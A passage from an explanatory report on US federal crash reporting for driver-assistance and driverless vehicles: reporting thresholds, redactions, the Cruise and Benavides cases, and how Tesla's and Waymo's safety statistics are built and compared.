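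The exemption therefore mainly covers minor collisions in which somebody else hits the ADS vehicle. It also appears to cover minor crashes that the ADS vehicle contributes to without hitting anything. For example, a driverless taxi might cut in front of a car, and the other driver might scrape a wheel on the kerb while avoiding it. If the damage comes to $600 and nobody is hurt, the company doesn't have to report the crash.

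The $1,000 threshold is not adjusted for inflation. As repairs become more expensive, more of these bumps will exceed it, and the count will rise even if the taxis drive as they did before.

Anyone using an older description of the order may assume that a tow-away still makes a Level 2 crash reportable. In September 2025, three months after the change, the data definitions on NHTSA's web page still reflected the 2023 version.

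### A fall in crashes that comes only from the rule

Suppose a fleet of Level 2 cars has an average of ten fatal crashes a year. Chance alone will often make the number seven or 13, so a real improvement of 20 percent would be hard to see in a single year. If the same fleet has 1,000 reportable crashes, chance typically moves the total by only about 30, and a 20 percent improvement would be obvious. An analyst might therefore use all the reported crashes to estimate the fatal ones:

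estimated fatal crashes = reported crashes × share of past reported crashes that were fatal

This works only if the list of reportable crashes stays the same. In the invented example below, the company knows about every crash and the danger never changes. Each crash appears once, under the first description that fits.

| Outcome | Crashes each year | Reportable before June 16, 2025 | Reportable since |
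|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hospital | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Vulnerable road user struck | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Air bag | 330 | 330 | 330 |
| Vulnerable road user involved but not struck | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tow-away only | 390 | 390 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **600** |

Only the reporting rule has changed, so the count falls by 40 percent while ten fatal crashes still happen every year. An analyst who applies the old fatal share of 1 percent to the 600 crashes will estimate six fatal crashes instead of ten and think the cars are getting safer. Another analyst may notice that the fatal share has risen from 1 percent to 1.7 percent and conclude that Level 2 crashes have become much deadlier.

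Annual totals make the break harder to spot because the rule changed partway through the year. If the crashes are spread evenly and companies learn of them immediately, the totals are 1,000 for 2024, about 782 for 2025 and 600 for 2026. On a chart this looks like two years of steady progress, while monthly figures would show a single drop in June 2025.

The real break could be much smaller or larger than 40 percent. In its 2026 paperwork filing, NHTSA doesn't estimate how many Level 2 reports the tow-away change removed. Analysts could roughly estimate the number by applying the 2025 criteria to the older reports.

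The rule change affected the ADS figures differently. Tow-aways are still reportable, so the more serious ADS crashes are easier to compare before and after June 2025, but some of the minor collisions with the least costly damage are no longer reported. Comparing Level 2 crashes with ADS crashes after that date also requires leaving out the ADS tow-aways, since there are no longer matching reports for Level 2.

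The 2025 amendment also cut duplicate reports. Previously, a developer and the company operating its taxis both had to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information. Suppose 100 crashes used to produce 140 reports because both companies reported 40 of them. If each crash now produces one report, the number of reports falls by 29 percent while the number of crashes stays the same. Counting crashes instead of reports avoids this problem, provided NHTSA has matched the duplicates correctly.

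### When an injury becomes a death

A person reported as injured can later die, as the motorcyclist did in the invented crash at the start. Suppose that crash happened on October 10, the maker reported an injury on October 15, and she died on October 21.

The company must update its report if it receives materially new or different information about the highest alleged injury severity, one of nine fields that NHTSA lists for updates. The others include whether the system was engaged, whether any air bags deployed and the written account of the crash. The update is due by the fifteenth of the month after the company receives the information. A company that learns of a death on October 25 has until November 15 to report it, but one that learns on November 2 has until December 15. The federal data may therefore still show an injury almost two months after the victim's death, even if the company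 complies fully with the order.

Under the earlier versions, the company would have had to file a second report on the tenth day even if it had learned nothing new. That report could have included a death on the eighth day, but not the motorcyclist's on the eleventh. NHTSA noted in its December 2021 filing that the second report didn't have to contain any additional information. Its main benefit was probably that somebody at the company had to look at the case again.

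The longer deadline for the first report partly makes up for that loss. If a victim dies on the third day, a company reporting on the first day can record only an injury, but one reporting on the fifth can record the death if it knows about it.

A death is more likely to go uncounted when the crash itself wasn't reportable. Suppose a Level 2 car slides into a ditch, no air bag deploys, and the driver goes home after a tow truck takes the car away. Three days later he dies at home of a head injury. The order defines notice in terms of each reportable outcome as well as the crash itself, so on a plain reading the company has five days to report after it hears of the death, but it files nothing if it never hears.

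Before June 2025, the tow-away alone would have required a report. NHTSA would have had a record of the crash, even if it showed no death, and might have looked into it. Deaths must still be reported under the 2025 amendment, but the data can miss one because the report that might have led someone to it is no longer required. This is probably rare, because most people with fatal injuries go to hospital before they die, which makes the crash reportable.

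A similar problem could arise with a minor ADS crash that the company reports monthly, because the duty to update applies only to crashes first reported on the five-day track. But a later death would meet the five-day criteria, so the company would apparently have to file a new report once it learned of the death.

NHTSA expects companies to update about 9 percent of their Level 2 reports and 4 percent of their five-day ADS reports. These percentages cover changes to any of the nine fields, so they don't show how many injuries later become deaths.

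### The argument over the burden of reporting

NHTSA says it made the 2025 changes to reduce the burden on companies while keeping the reports it needs. Its case for extending the deadline is good. Companies had complained that the one-day limit forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays and made inaccurate reports more likely. NHTSA acknowledged that its follow-up often didn't begin for several days, and said that most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash.

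That last argument is weaker, because a company with something to hide is the least likely to call. But moving the deadline from one day to five doesn't remove any crashes from the data. NHTSA still wants the more serious reports within five days because valuable information might otherwise be lost.

The May 2026 filing gives the agency's estimate of the work that remains.

| Type of report | Expected each year | Hours for companies |
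|---|---|---|
| Level 2, first report | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, update | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, first report within five days | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, update | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly report | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| **Total** | **9,574** | **19,206** |

Setting up new accounts adds two hours, for a total of 19,208 hours. NHTSA compares this with 31,319 hours under the previous version, a reduction of about 39 percent. In the same filing, it also gives the reduction as 30,220.5 hours, which doesn't match those totals. NHTSA calls its figure of 3,704 Level 2 reports a high-end estimate, so a lower count next year wouldn't by itself show that driving had become safer.

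NHTSA estimates the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company, based on the average of 110 companies it expects to be covered. One report takes about two hours and costs about $253. If dropping Level 2 tow-aways removed 1,000 reports a year, a number chosen only for illustration, the whole industry would save about $253,000 in direct costs.

The saving may be larger, because those two hours cover compiling and submitting a report, not checking crashes that turn out not to qualify. A maker that hears of a tow-away with no injury, air bag deployment or struck pedestrian no longer has to find out whether its Level 2 system was on. That could save a good deal of work for a company that receives thousands of claims a year.

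NHTSA's case is weaker on the information it loses. The slippery-road and steering-override crashes in its Autopilot investigation killed nobody, but they helped the agency identify weaknesses in the design. Some may have required nothing more than a tow, and a similar crash today could go unreported. Consumer Reports told NHTSA in 2026 that mandatory incident reporting remains essential to the agency's safety work.

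NHTSA says it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its safety reviews. It could support this claim by publishing how many investigations or follow-up inquiries began with a Level 2 tow-away crash. If there were hardly any, NHTSA could easily defend the change as a way to save work, but anyone estimating deaths from less severe crashes would still lose a consistent data series.

Most of the comments NHTSA received in 2026 explicitly supported continuing the order. The current version will expire on April 24, 2028, unless NHTSA renews or replaces it.

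The reporting requirement also needs separate approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal paperwork. According to the standard notice for the reporting form, companies don't have to respond without a current approval, and NHTSA can't penalise them if they don't. OMB last approved the reports in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for a "reinstatement", which suggests the approval had lapsed. Deaths would have stayed on the list during any gap, but a company that failed to report one might have had a defence against a fine.

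## Late corrections, missing facts and redacted reports

A company can report a fatal crash on time, so that the death is counted, but redact the facts outsiders need to work out what the driving system did. Other reports omit a fact that changes how the crash should be interpreted. Sometimes the death is missing from the public file until a late report or correction arrives.

### The three fields a company can keep secret

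NHTSA's order lets companies claim confidential business information in only three fields of a report. *Hands Off No More* (2021), a guide by the law firm Jones Day, identified the same three fields in the original order.

| Field | What the public can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the driving system | Whether Autopilot or FSD was on, and whether crashes became rarer after an update |
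| Whether the car was within its operational design domain | Whether the system was on somewhere it wasn't designed to work |
| Narrative | What the car and the driver did, and in what order |

NHTSA treats everything else on the form as public, because police reports and its own crash databases already contain that kind of information. To claim that one of the three fields is confidential, a company ticks a box and sends the agency a letter with its reasons. The form then hides the whole answer in the version and design domain fields. In the narrative, the company has to put brackets around the words it wants hidden, and the agency says claims should be "narrowly tailored". The public version of the form hides the text as soon as the company marks it, although NHTSA may reject the claim.

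NHTSA still receives the full report. In its May 2026 notice, it described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and redaction does little harm to that purpose. Redaction instead harms researchers, journalists and car buyers, as well as anyone who wants to check whether NHTSA is following up the right crashes.

### How much Tesla redacts

Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 reports, about 85 percent of the total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation that the electric-vehicle news site Electrek began in September 2026. Tesla claims confidentiality for all three fields on virtually every report and has redacted 99.9 percent of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of theirs. Tesla's redactions hide about 85 percent of all Level 2 narratives, so those that remain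 readable are mostly about other companies' cars.

Electrek says Tesla has done this every year since 2019, two years before the order existed. Electrek is presumably sorting reports by crash date, since a company that first heard of a 2019 crash through a lawsuit in 2022 would have had to report it.

The totals are less certain than the pattern of redaction. The Dawn Project's figure from the same federal data, 3,069 crashes, is about a quarter lower than Electrek's. The two may have used different releases of the data, or one may have counted reports and the other crashes. Monthly figures provide another rough check. In *Tesla's record month*, Electrek's editor Lambert (2026) counts 236 Tesla reports for July 2026, up from 135 in March. At July's rate, Tesla would file 2,832 reports a year. If that were 85 percent of the industry's total, all companies together would file about 3,300, below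 NHTSA's high-end forecast of 3,704.

Tesla's share of the reports doesn't measure how dangerous its cars are. Electrek believes that Teslas cover more miles with driver assistance on than any other make, and Tesla's telematics also detect crashes that other makers would miss.

### The case for secrecy

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the hidden details. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports the newspaper's complaint that the agency "withholds critical details about the technologies in use". NHTSA replied that the law exempts this information from disclosure. Tesla argued that competitors could use it to analyse each version of its software and perhaps work out how many crashes were linked to each. The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla cries competitive harm over self driving crash data disclosure*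 quotes the filing's claim that competitors could "assess the efficacy" of Tesla's hardware and software, which could harm the company financially.

In 2026, a federal judge largely agreed, finding that the version data and the narratives qualify as confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm, according to the legal news report *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge found that NHTSA had not shown any such harm from releasing the design domain field. In an earlier case about NHTSA's oversight of Tesla, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), another judge let the agency withhold commercial information it had obtained from the company.

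The problem with Tesla's argument is that safety researchers would use the data much as competitors would, to assess how well each version works. Tesla does have a fair point if crash counts are published alone, because a version installed on two million cars can have more crashes than one installed on 50,000 even if it is safer. But Tesla could address that by also publishing the miles driven on each version.

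Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but thinks the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. That seems right for most of a crash narrative, since a competitor would probably gain little from learning that a car failed to slow for a motorcycle. The other large makers publish their narratives, which also weakens Tesla's case for redacting its own, although they file far fewer reports and so have less to lose.

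Tesla was the only company operating automated driving systems that completely redacted its crash narratives, until it unredacted all 17 in 2026. Electrek, which has been very critical of Tesla's secrecy, concluded that most of those crashes were not the system's fault, though it found some of them concerning. The redactions had therefore hidden some evidence in Tesla's favour. The court ruling allows NHTSA to withhold the Level 2 narratives, but Tesla can still publish them itself.

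Popa reports that the Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

### Matching redacted reports to local news

The public version of a Tesla report still shows the city, state, month, car model, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Electrek's reporters compare these details with local news stories about fatal crashes. They convert the report's time from UTC to local time before comparing it with the time the police gave. They also check that the place, car and fatal outcome match, and that no other crash that month fits.

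In Moraine, Ohio, for example, Tesla logged a fatal crash with a motorcycle at 00:09 UTC, or 8:09 p.m. local time. Police had said a motorcyclist died there at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in the city that month.

By mid-October 2026 Electrek's list had nine matched crashes. Two are the cars that had stopped in live freeway lanes. These are the other seven:

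| Place | Public account | What Tesla's report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | Car left the road and hit a park pool; possible medical episode | Assistance engaged, 104 mph |
| Batavia, Illinois | Car turning left struck a pickup | Assistance engaged |
| Moraine, Ohio | "A sedan" struck a motorcyclist | The car was a Tesla Model X, with assistance engaged |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign | Assistance engaged, 4 mph |
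| Vinemont, Alabama | Car left the highway, hit two trees and caught fire | Assistance engaged, 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | Car "veered off" the interstate | Assistance engaged, 73 mph |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Driver "lost control" and crossed the median | Assistance engaged |

In September, Lambert described four fatal crashes from July, which killed seven people. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported another three in November. The July crashes may overlap with the list of nine, so adding the three figures could count some crashes twice.

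Suppose a reporter accepts any news story that puts a crash within ten minutes of the time in Tesla's report. That window covers 20 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so an unrelated crash has about a 1.4 percent chance of matching. A false match on time is therefore unlikely in a town with one other fatal crash that month, but in a large city with 20 others, the chance of at least one is about 24 percent (1 − (71/72)²⁰). Checking the car's model reduces the risk a good deal. However, fatal crashes cluster at night, so a chance match on time is more likely for a night-time crash than in the figures above.

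In the Moraine match, the car fits less well than the time. News outlets described a sedan, but a Model X is an SUV. A witness or police officer could easily have made that mistake, and the match is still probably right because the city and the kind of victim are the same and the times differ by six minutes. But the car can't be used as further evidence for the match. The claim that no other crash fits also depends on a complete list of crashes, which local news doesn't provide. If the crash in Tesla's report never made the news, a similar one that did could be mistaken for it. Time zones could also lead a reporter to search the wrong month, since an 8:09 p.m. crash in Ohio on July 31 happened on August 1 in UTC.

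Electrek has asked police for their records, which should settle most doubts about whether two accounts describe the same crash but may not show which system was on. Electrek suspects FSD in Batavia because the car was turning left, and in Buena Vista Township because of the stop sign, since FSD is meant to handle both situations. But because of the order's 30-second window, the report would be the same if a driver had switched off Autopilot on the approach and turned manually. Outsiders can't rule that out without the version and the narrative.

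Matching doesn't usually add a death to the federal count, because it starts from a death that Tesla has already reported. The public, and perhaps the victim's family, learn from the match that a driving system was involved. The matched crashes are also a poor sample of fatal Tesla crashes, because crashes are easier to match in a small town with a local newspaper than in Los Angeles.

Electrek saw the Vineland crash in the news, noticed that it was missing from the federal data, and found it in the next release. Until that release, anyone using NHTSA's file would have counted one death too few. The gap may have been just the normal delay between a crash and the next release, but Tesla's late reports, which NHTSA is auditing, left other crashes out of the data for months.

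### Unknown injuries and corrected reports

Some deaths may already be in the file without being recorded as deaths. Most of Tesla's reports give the severity of the crash as "Unknown", according to Electrek (2026). The more convincing of Electrek's two explanations is that the information comes from telematics, which can show that the air bags fired but not whether the driver died in hospital. Electrek also attributes the unknowns partly to redaction, but that can't be the direct cause, because severity is not one of the three fields a company may hide.

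A crash's severity can stay "Unknown" in a report if nobody tells the company about a death. If 3,000 of Tesla's reports had an unknown severity and one in 300 of those crashes killed somebody (both numbers are invented), there would be ten fatal crashes beyond those labelled fatal. The true number may well be lower, since a fatal crash usually makes the news.

Counting fatal reports can understate deaths even when every crash is labelled correctly, because the severity field records the worst injury and not how many people suffered it. In one of the July crashes, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, a Model 3 working as a rideshare turned left across the path of a motorcycle. Lambert reports that the motorcyclist, his passenger and a passenger in the Tesla all died, but the crash counts as one fatal report. There were four fatal reports for the month and seven deaths.

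Corrections can also bring the count down. Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022) describes eleven deaths in NHTSA's data, one of which involved a Ford pickup. Ford explained that it had to report fatal crashes quickly, and that it later found the truck didn't have its Level 2 system. The correct total was ten, but anyone who had saved the first version of the data would still have eleven. Ford did nothing wrong, since a rule that demands fast reports will produce some false ones, and it would be worse if companies waited until they were certain.

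NHTSA requires each update to a crash report to be a complete new report rather than a note attached to the old one. Counting every version would therefore count some deaths twice, while keeping only the first would miss people who died after the company filed it. The safest approach is to use the latest version for each crash and give the date the data were downloaded.

### What Cruise left out

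On the evening of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, which its employees already knew about. It left the dragging out again in the follow-up report that the order then required after ten days.

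The omission left the crash in the count but hid the taxi's own mistake. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over instead of staying where it was. A reader of the first reports would have concluded that another driver had caused the crash and that the taxi had done its best to stop. That November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision, which was the part of the crash it had not reported.

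California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, while Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it, and that internet problems had interrupted some showings. The lawyers did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators.

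In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. That admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' more favorable account, and it is much stronger evidence of intent than anything in the public record about when Autopilot switches off.

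Cruise broke the law by keeping a fact from NHTSA, whereas Tesla's redactions keep facts from the public with NHTSA's knowledge. But redaction makes an omission like Cruise's harder to catch. A witness or paramedic who reads a published narrative may notice that it leaves out something they saw. If the narrative is blacked out, only the agency can notice the omission, and it needs another source to compare the narrative with.

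### The stored data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit can give outsiders data that federal reports don't contain. In April 2019, two years before the order, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 miles an hour while its driver was reaching for his dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

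Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of its video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have this data. The plaintiffs' forensic expert then recovered evidence from the car's computer that the upload had succeeded, and Tesla found the file on its servers. At trial, Tesla's lawyers admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden the data on purpose.

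In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

The file's recovery shows that a company can say it has no data when a copy is on its own server, and that an outsider may need the car's computer and an expert to find out. The verdict doesn't establish that Tesla hid the file or mislaid data from other crashes. If the crash had happened under the federal order, the upload would probably have counted as notice.

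Police investigating a crash often depend on the manufacturer for the same kind of data. In the Pattonsburg case, Electrek has asked the Missouri State Highway Patrol whether its investigators received the car's raw telemetry or only Tesla's interpretation of it.

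## How filtered counts become safety claims

Each death missing from the count lowers the published fatality rate. Suppose the use of a driving system leads to 100 deaths over 10 billion miles, a true rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles. The attribution rule covers 90 percent of the deaths, the maker learns of 80 percent of those, all of which are reportable, and 95 percent of its reports correctly show a death. The count is then about 68 (100 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95), and the published rate is 0.68 per 100 million miles.

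The figure for human drivers usually comes from the federal census of road deaths, which misses very few. If human drivers also have a true rate of 1.0, their published rate will be close to 1.0. The system will look 32 percent safer than human drivers, although it is just as deadly and no single step removed more than a fifth of the deaths.

Anyone who knew the three shares could recover the real number of deaths by dividing the 68 counted deaths by the product of the shares. But small errors in the shares compound. If each share could be five percentage points higher or lower, the real number could be anywhere from about 84 to about 119.

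### Why a few deaths can move a rate

Suppose a fleet drives 500 million miles in a year and six people die, a rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. If the company attributes two of the deaths to the drivers instead, the rate falls to 0.8. This apparent improvement of a third comes entirely from two decisions about individual crashes.

Chance can also change a number this small. Counts of rare, independent events tend to follow a Poisson distribution, which statisticians use to calculate a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well.

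| Deaths counted | Miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 million | 1.2 | 0.44 to 2.61 |
| 4 | 500 million | 0.8 | 0.22 to 2.05 |
| 60 | 5 billion | 1.2 | 0.92 to 1.54 |
| 40 | 5 billion | 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.09 |

The uncertainty intervals for six deaths and four deaths mostly overlap, so a drop from six to four doesn't establish that the risk has fallen. If ten people died over two years with equal mileage and equal risk, chance alone would put four or fewer of the deaths in the second year about 38 percent of the time.

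More miles reduce the role of chance but do not correct errors in attribution. In the last row of the table, a company with ten times the mileage has reattributed 20 of its 60 deaths. The interval is narrow and excludes the true rate of 1.2, so a large fleet can make a wrong rate look well established.

### What Tesla's safety page counts

Tesla doesn't publish a fatality rate for FSD. According to Koopman, the company says this is because the automatic crash data from its cars don't record whether anybody died. He replies that Tesla could check its own insurance records and already has to report deaths to NHTSA.

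Tesla's headline figure is miles per major collision, meaning one in which an air bag or another restraint fires. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* summarises the October 2026 update, which covers the previous twelve months in North America. Cars on FSD drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions. Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault, including those in which FSD switched off during the last five seconds before impact.

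With that many collisions, chance could shift the rate by only about 5 percent either way. It is harder to decide which drivers and cars to compare it with. Tesla's main claim is nine times fewer major collisions than the estimated US average, but that advantage can be split into three steps using the company's own figures.

| Group | Miles per major collision | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
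| Estimated US average | 660,164 | |
| Tesla without active safety features (pre-2014), driven manually | 845,915 | 1.28 times |
| Tesla with active safety features, driven manually | 2,031,221 | 2.40 times |
| Tesla on FSD | 6,006,200 | 2.96 times |

The three factors multiply to 9.1. FSD can't account for the 1.28, because the cars in that row don't have it. Those cars are also roughly as old as the average American car, so newer technology doesn't explain the difference either. Koopman noticed a similar gap in Tesla's November 2025 figures and suggested that Tesla owners might drive better or in less risky places, or that Tesla might be missing some crashes.

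The 2.40 probably comes largely from newer cars with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which work without FSD. That leaves a factor of about three for FSD. Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid", which is a good reason to use three as the headline figure instead of nine.

Even a factor of three may overstate FSD's effect on safety, since drivers choose when to use it. Koopman argues that they tend to use it on easier miles, and that some hard miles are missing from its record because FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare.

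A difference in road mix alone can make FSD look safer than manual driving. Suppose the two are equally safe on each type of road, with 0.2 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.6 elsewhere. If manual drivers do 30 percent of their miles on highways, their overall rate is 0.48. If FSD does 58 percent of its miles there, its overall rate is 0.37, which makes it look 23 percent safer.

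Tesla has published figures for each type of road, which removes much of this problem. For about 3 billion kilometres driven in 2025, EVWire reports reductions in major collisions of 44.7 percent on highways, 68.8 percent on arterial roads, 49.6 percent on urban roads and 40.3 percent on local streets. ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) gives the same figures, rounded. On three of the four types of road, FSD had more than half as many major collisions as manual driving. These differences are still large if they are real, but much smaller than a factor of nine.

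The advantage is similar in Australia and New Zealand. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* reports one collision of any kind every 1.78 million kilometres on FSD and every 1.07 million in manually driven Teslas, a 40 percent reduction. The distances imply about 90 collisions on FSD, so allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be from about 26 to 52 percent. techAU treats a discount from the insurer Zurich as confirmation that FSD is safer, but insurers can also offer discounts to attract customers. Zurich's claims data for comparable drivers with and without FSD would be better evidence.

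### Tesla's small European numbers

In Europe, Tesla claims 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre on FSD than in manual driving. Lautier, in *Le FSD de Tesla éviterait trois accidents sur quatre !*, gives the counts behind that figure. Between April and August, cars on FSD had three collisions on motorways and nine on other roads, while the same models driven manually had 137 and 490.

A factor of 4.1 means that about 49 collisions would have happened on FSD at the manual rate, instead of 12. Allowing for chance in the count of 12, the true factor could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 7.9. This range is strong evidence that the two groups differ, but it only weakly supports a figure as exact as 4.1.

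The count of 12 FSD collisions is also sensitive to attribution. If a longer window moved five of the 627 manual collisions to FSD, the factor would fall from 4.1 to 2.9. The manual rate would barely change, because those five are less than 1 percent of the manual total.

Lautier also cites experts who told Reuters in June that Tesla counts only crashes that set off an air bag, while the reference figures include every crash. This mismatch is a serious problem when the reference figures come from the police. It matters less for the comparison of 12 with 627, since both counts come from Tesla's own cars and presumably use the same definition.

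Tesla also says its European test cars drove more than 793,000 miles on FSD with no collisions "observed due to FSD (Supervised) performance". The words "due to" exclude any crash that Tesla blames on something else. The distance is also short. At the rate for manually driven Teslas in North America, a fleet would average about 0.4 major collisions over 793,000 miles, so it would have no major collisions about two-thirds of the time.

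### Air-bag crashes against police-reported crashes

Suppose a driving system and a group of human drivers each have 1,000 police-reported crashes over the same distance, and 180 of each group's crashes involve an air bag, in line with NHTSA's national figure of 18 percent.

| Crashes counted for the system | Crashes counted for human drivers | Apparent advantage of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported: 1,000 | Police-reported: 1,000 | None |
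| Air bag: 180 | Air bag: 180 | None |
| Air bag: 180 | Police-reported: 1,000 | 5.6 times fewer crashes |

The system in the last row looks more than five times safer because of the definitions alone.

Tesla's older Autopilot reports may have compared crash rates that used different definitions of a crash. Kothari (2024), in *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, quotes one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot and one per 670,000 miles for the United States, a ratio of 10.6. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically counted only crashes that set off an air bag or another pyrotechnic device. If the national figure included every police-reported crash, and Tesla had counted only air bag crashes, matching the definitions would cut the ratio to about 1.9. Tesla also counted crashes that set off other devices, such as seat belt pre-tensioners, so the right correction would be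 somewhat smaller. Autopilot was also mainly a highway system, so comparing it with human driving on highways would further reduce the remaining advantage.

On its current page, Tesla uses a better-matched US average. It counts crashes from a federal sample in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, then divides by the miles all vehicles drove. Tesla rejected the broader police sample because about 72 percent of the crashes in it caused only property damage.

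Koopman points out that a car can need towing even when no air bag or other restraint has deployed. Such a crash counts in the figures for the average American driver but not in Tesla's, and Tesla doesn't appear to correct for this.

For the national figure, Tesla's method also counts every vehicle in a tow-away crash. If a van hits a pick-up and only the pick-up needs towing, both count, even if the van just has a scratched bumper. A Tesla in the van's place would count only if its own restraints had fired. Waymo's figures for human drivers suggest how much this could matter. Per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have 1.61 crashes in which an air bag fires in any vehicle, but 1.06, about a third fewer, in which one fires in their own.

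Some of the differences make Tesla look worse by comparison. The national figure leaves out crashes not reported to the police, and its mileage includes trucks, even though crashes between trucks are not in the sample. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect.

Tesla based parts of the US average on data from its own cars. The federal sources don't divide crashes into highway and non-highway in a way that fits Tesla's data, so Tesla applied the proportions from its manually driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in the same way. When Tesla claims that FSD has seven times fewer minor collisions than average, that average is therefore partly inferred from Teslas.

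Mismatched units can also make a system look worse than it is. In 2022 there were about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company normally counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. If someone compares the company's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3, a fleet that crashes as often as everyone else will appear to crash 1.8 times as often. Tesla and Waymo both avoid this mistake.

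### How Waymo aligns the two sides

Waymo's comparison starts with the crash reports the company files under the SGO and the distance its taxis have driven without a human driver, 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The human figures come from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways.

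Waymo then adjusts both its own crash data and the human data to make them more comparable. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where its taxis drive most. It drops crashes that its cars contributed to without touching anything, because police records don't list a vehicle that made no contact. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to the police.

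| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag fires in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Air bag fires in own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would still be 74 percent. The air-bag figures have no such adjustment and show a similar advantage.

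The estimate for serious injuries and deaths depends on far fewer crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of 58, a 95 percent reduction. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction is still between about 85 and 99 percent. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90 percent.

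Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. A hypothetical fleet with no deaths in 271.3 million miles could still have a true rate of up to 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles (the top of the 95 percent interval). Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The study supports the idea that the taxis prevent deaths, but it can't replace a count of actual deaths.

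The comparison has other limits. The official mileage is an annual average, so Waymo can't match the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. Both totals leave out crashes without contact, so they miss any deaths in those crashes. Waymo's method matches areas, not individual trips, so Quartz (2026) overstates the match when it describes the human drivers as "traveling identical routes".

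Waymo runs this analysis of its own product and supplies the mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review, but its mileage also came from the company. Anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat the calculation, which would expose an arithmetic error or a biased choice of benchmark but not a wrong mileage figure.

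The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. It found that Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS is more independent than Waymo, but Waymo lists it among its research partners. The 68 percent figure includes many less serious crashes, so it doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure for injuries.

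### Comparing crash types without mileage

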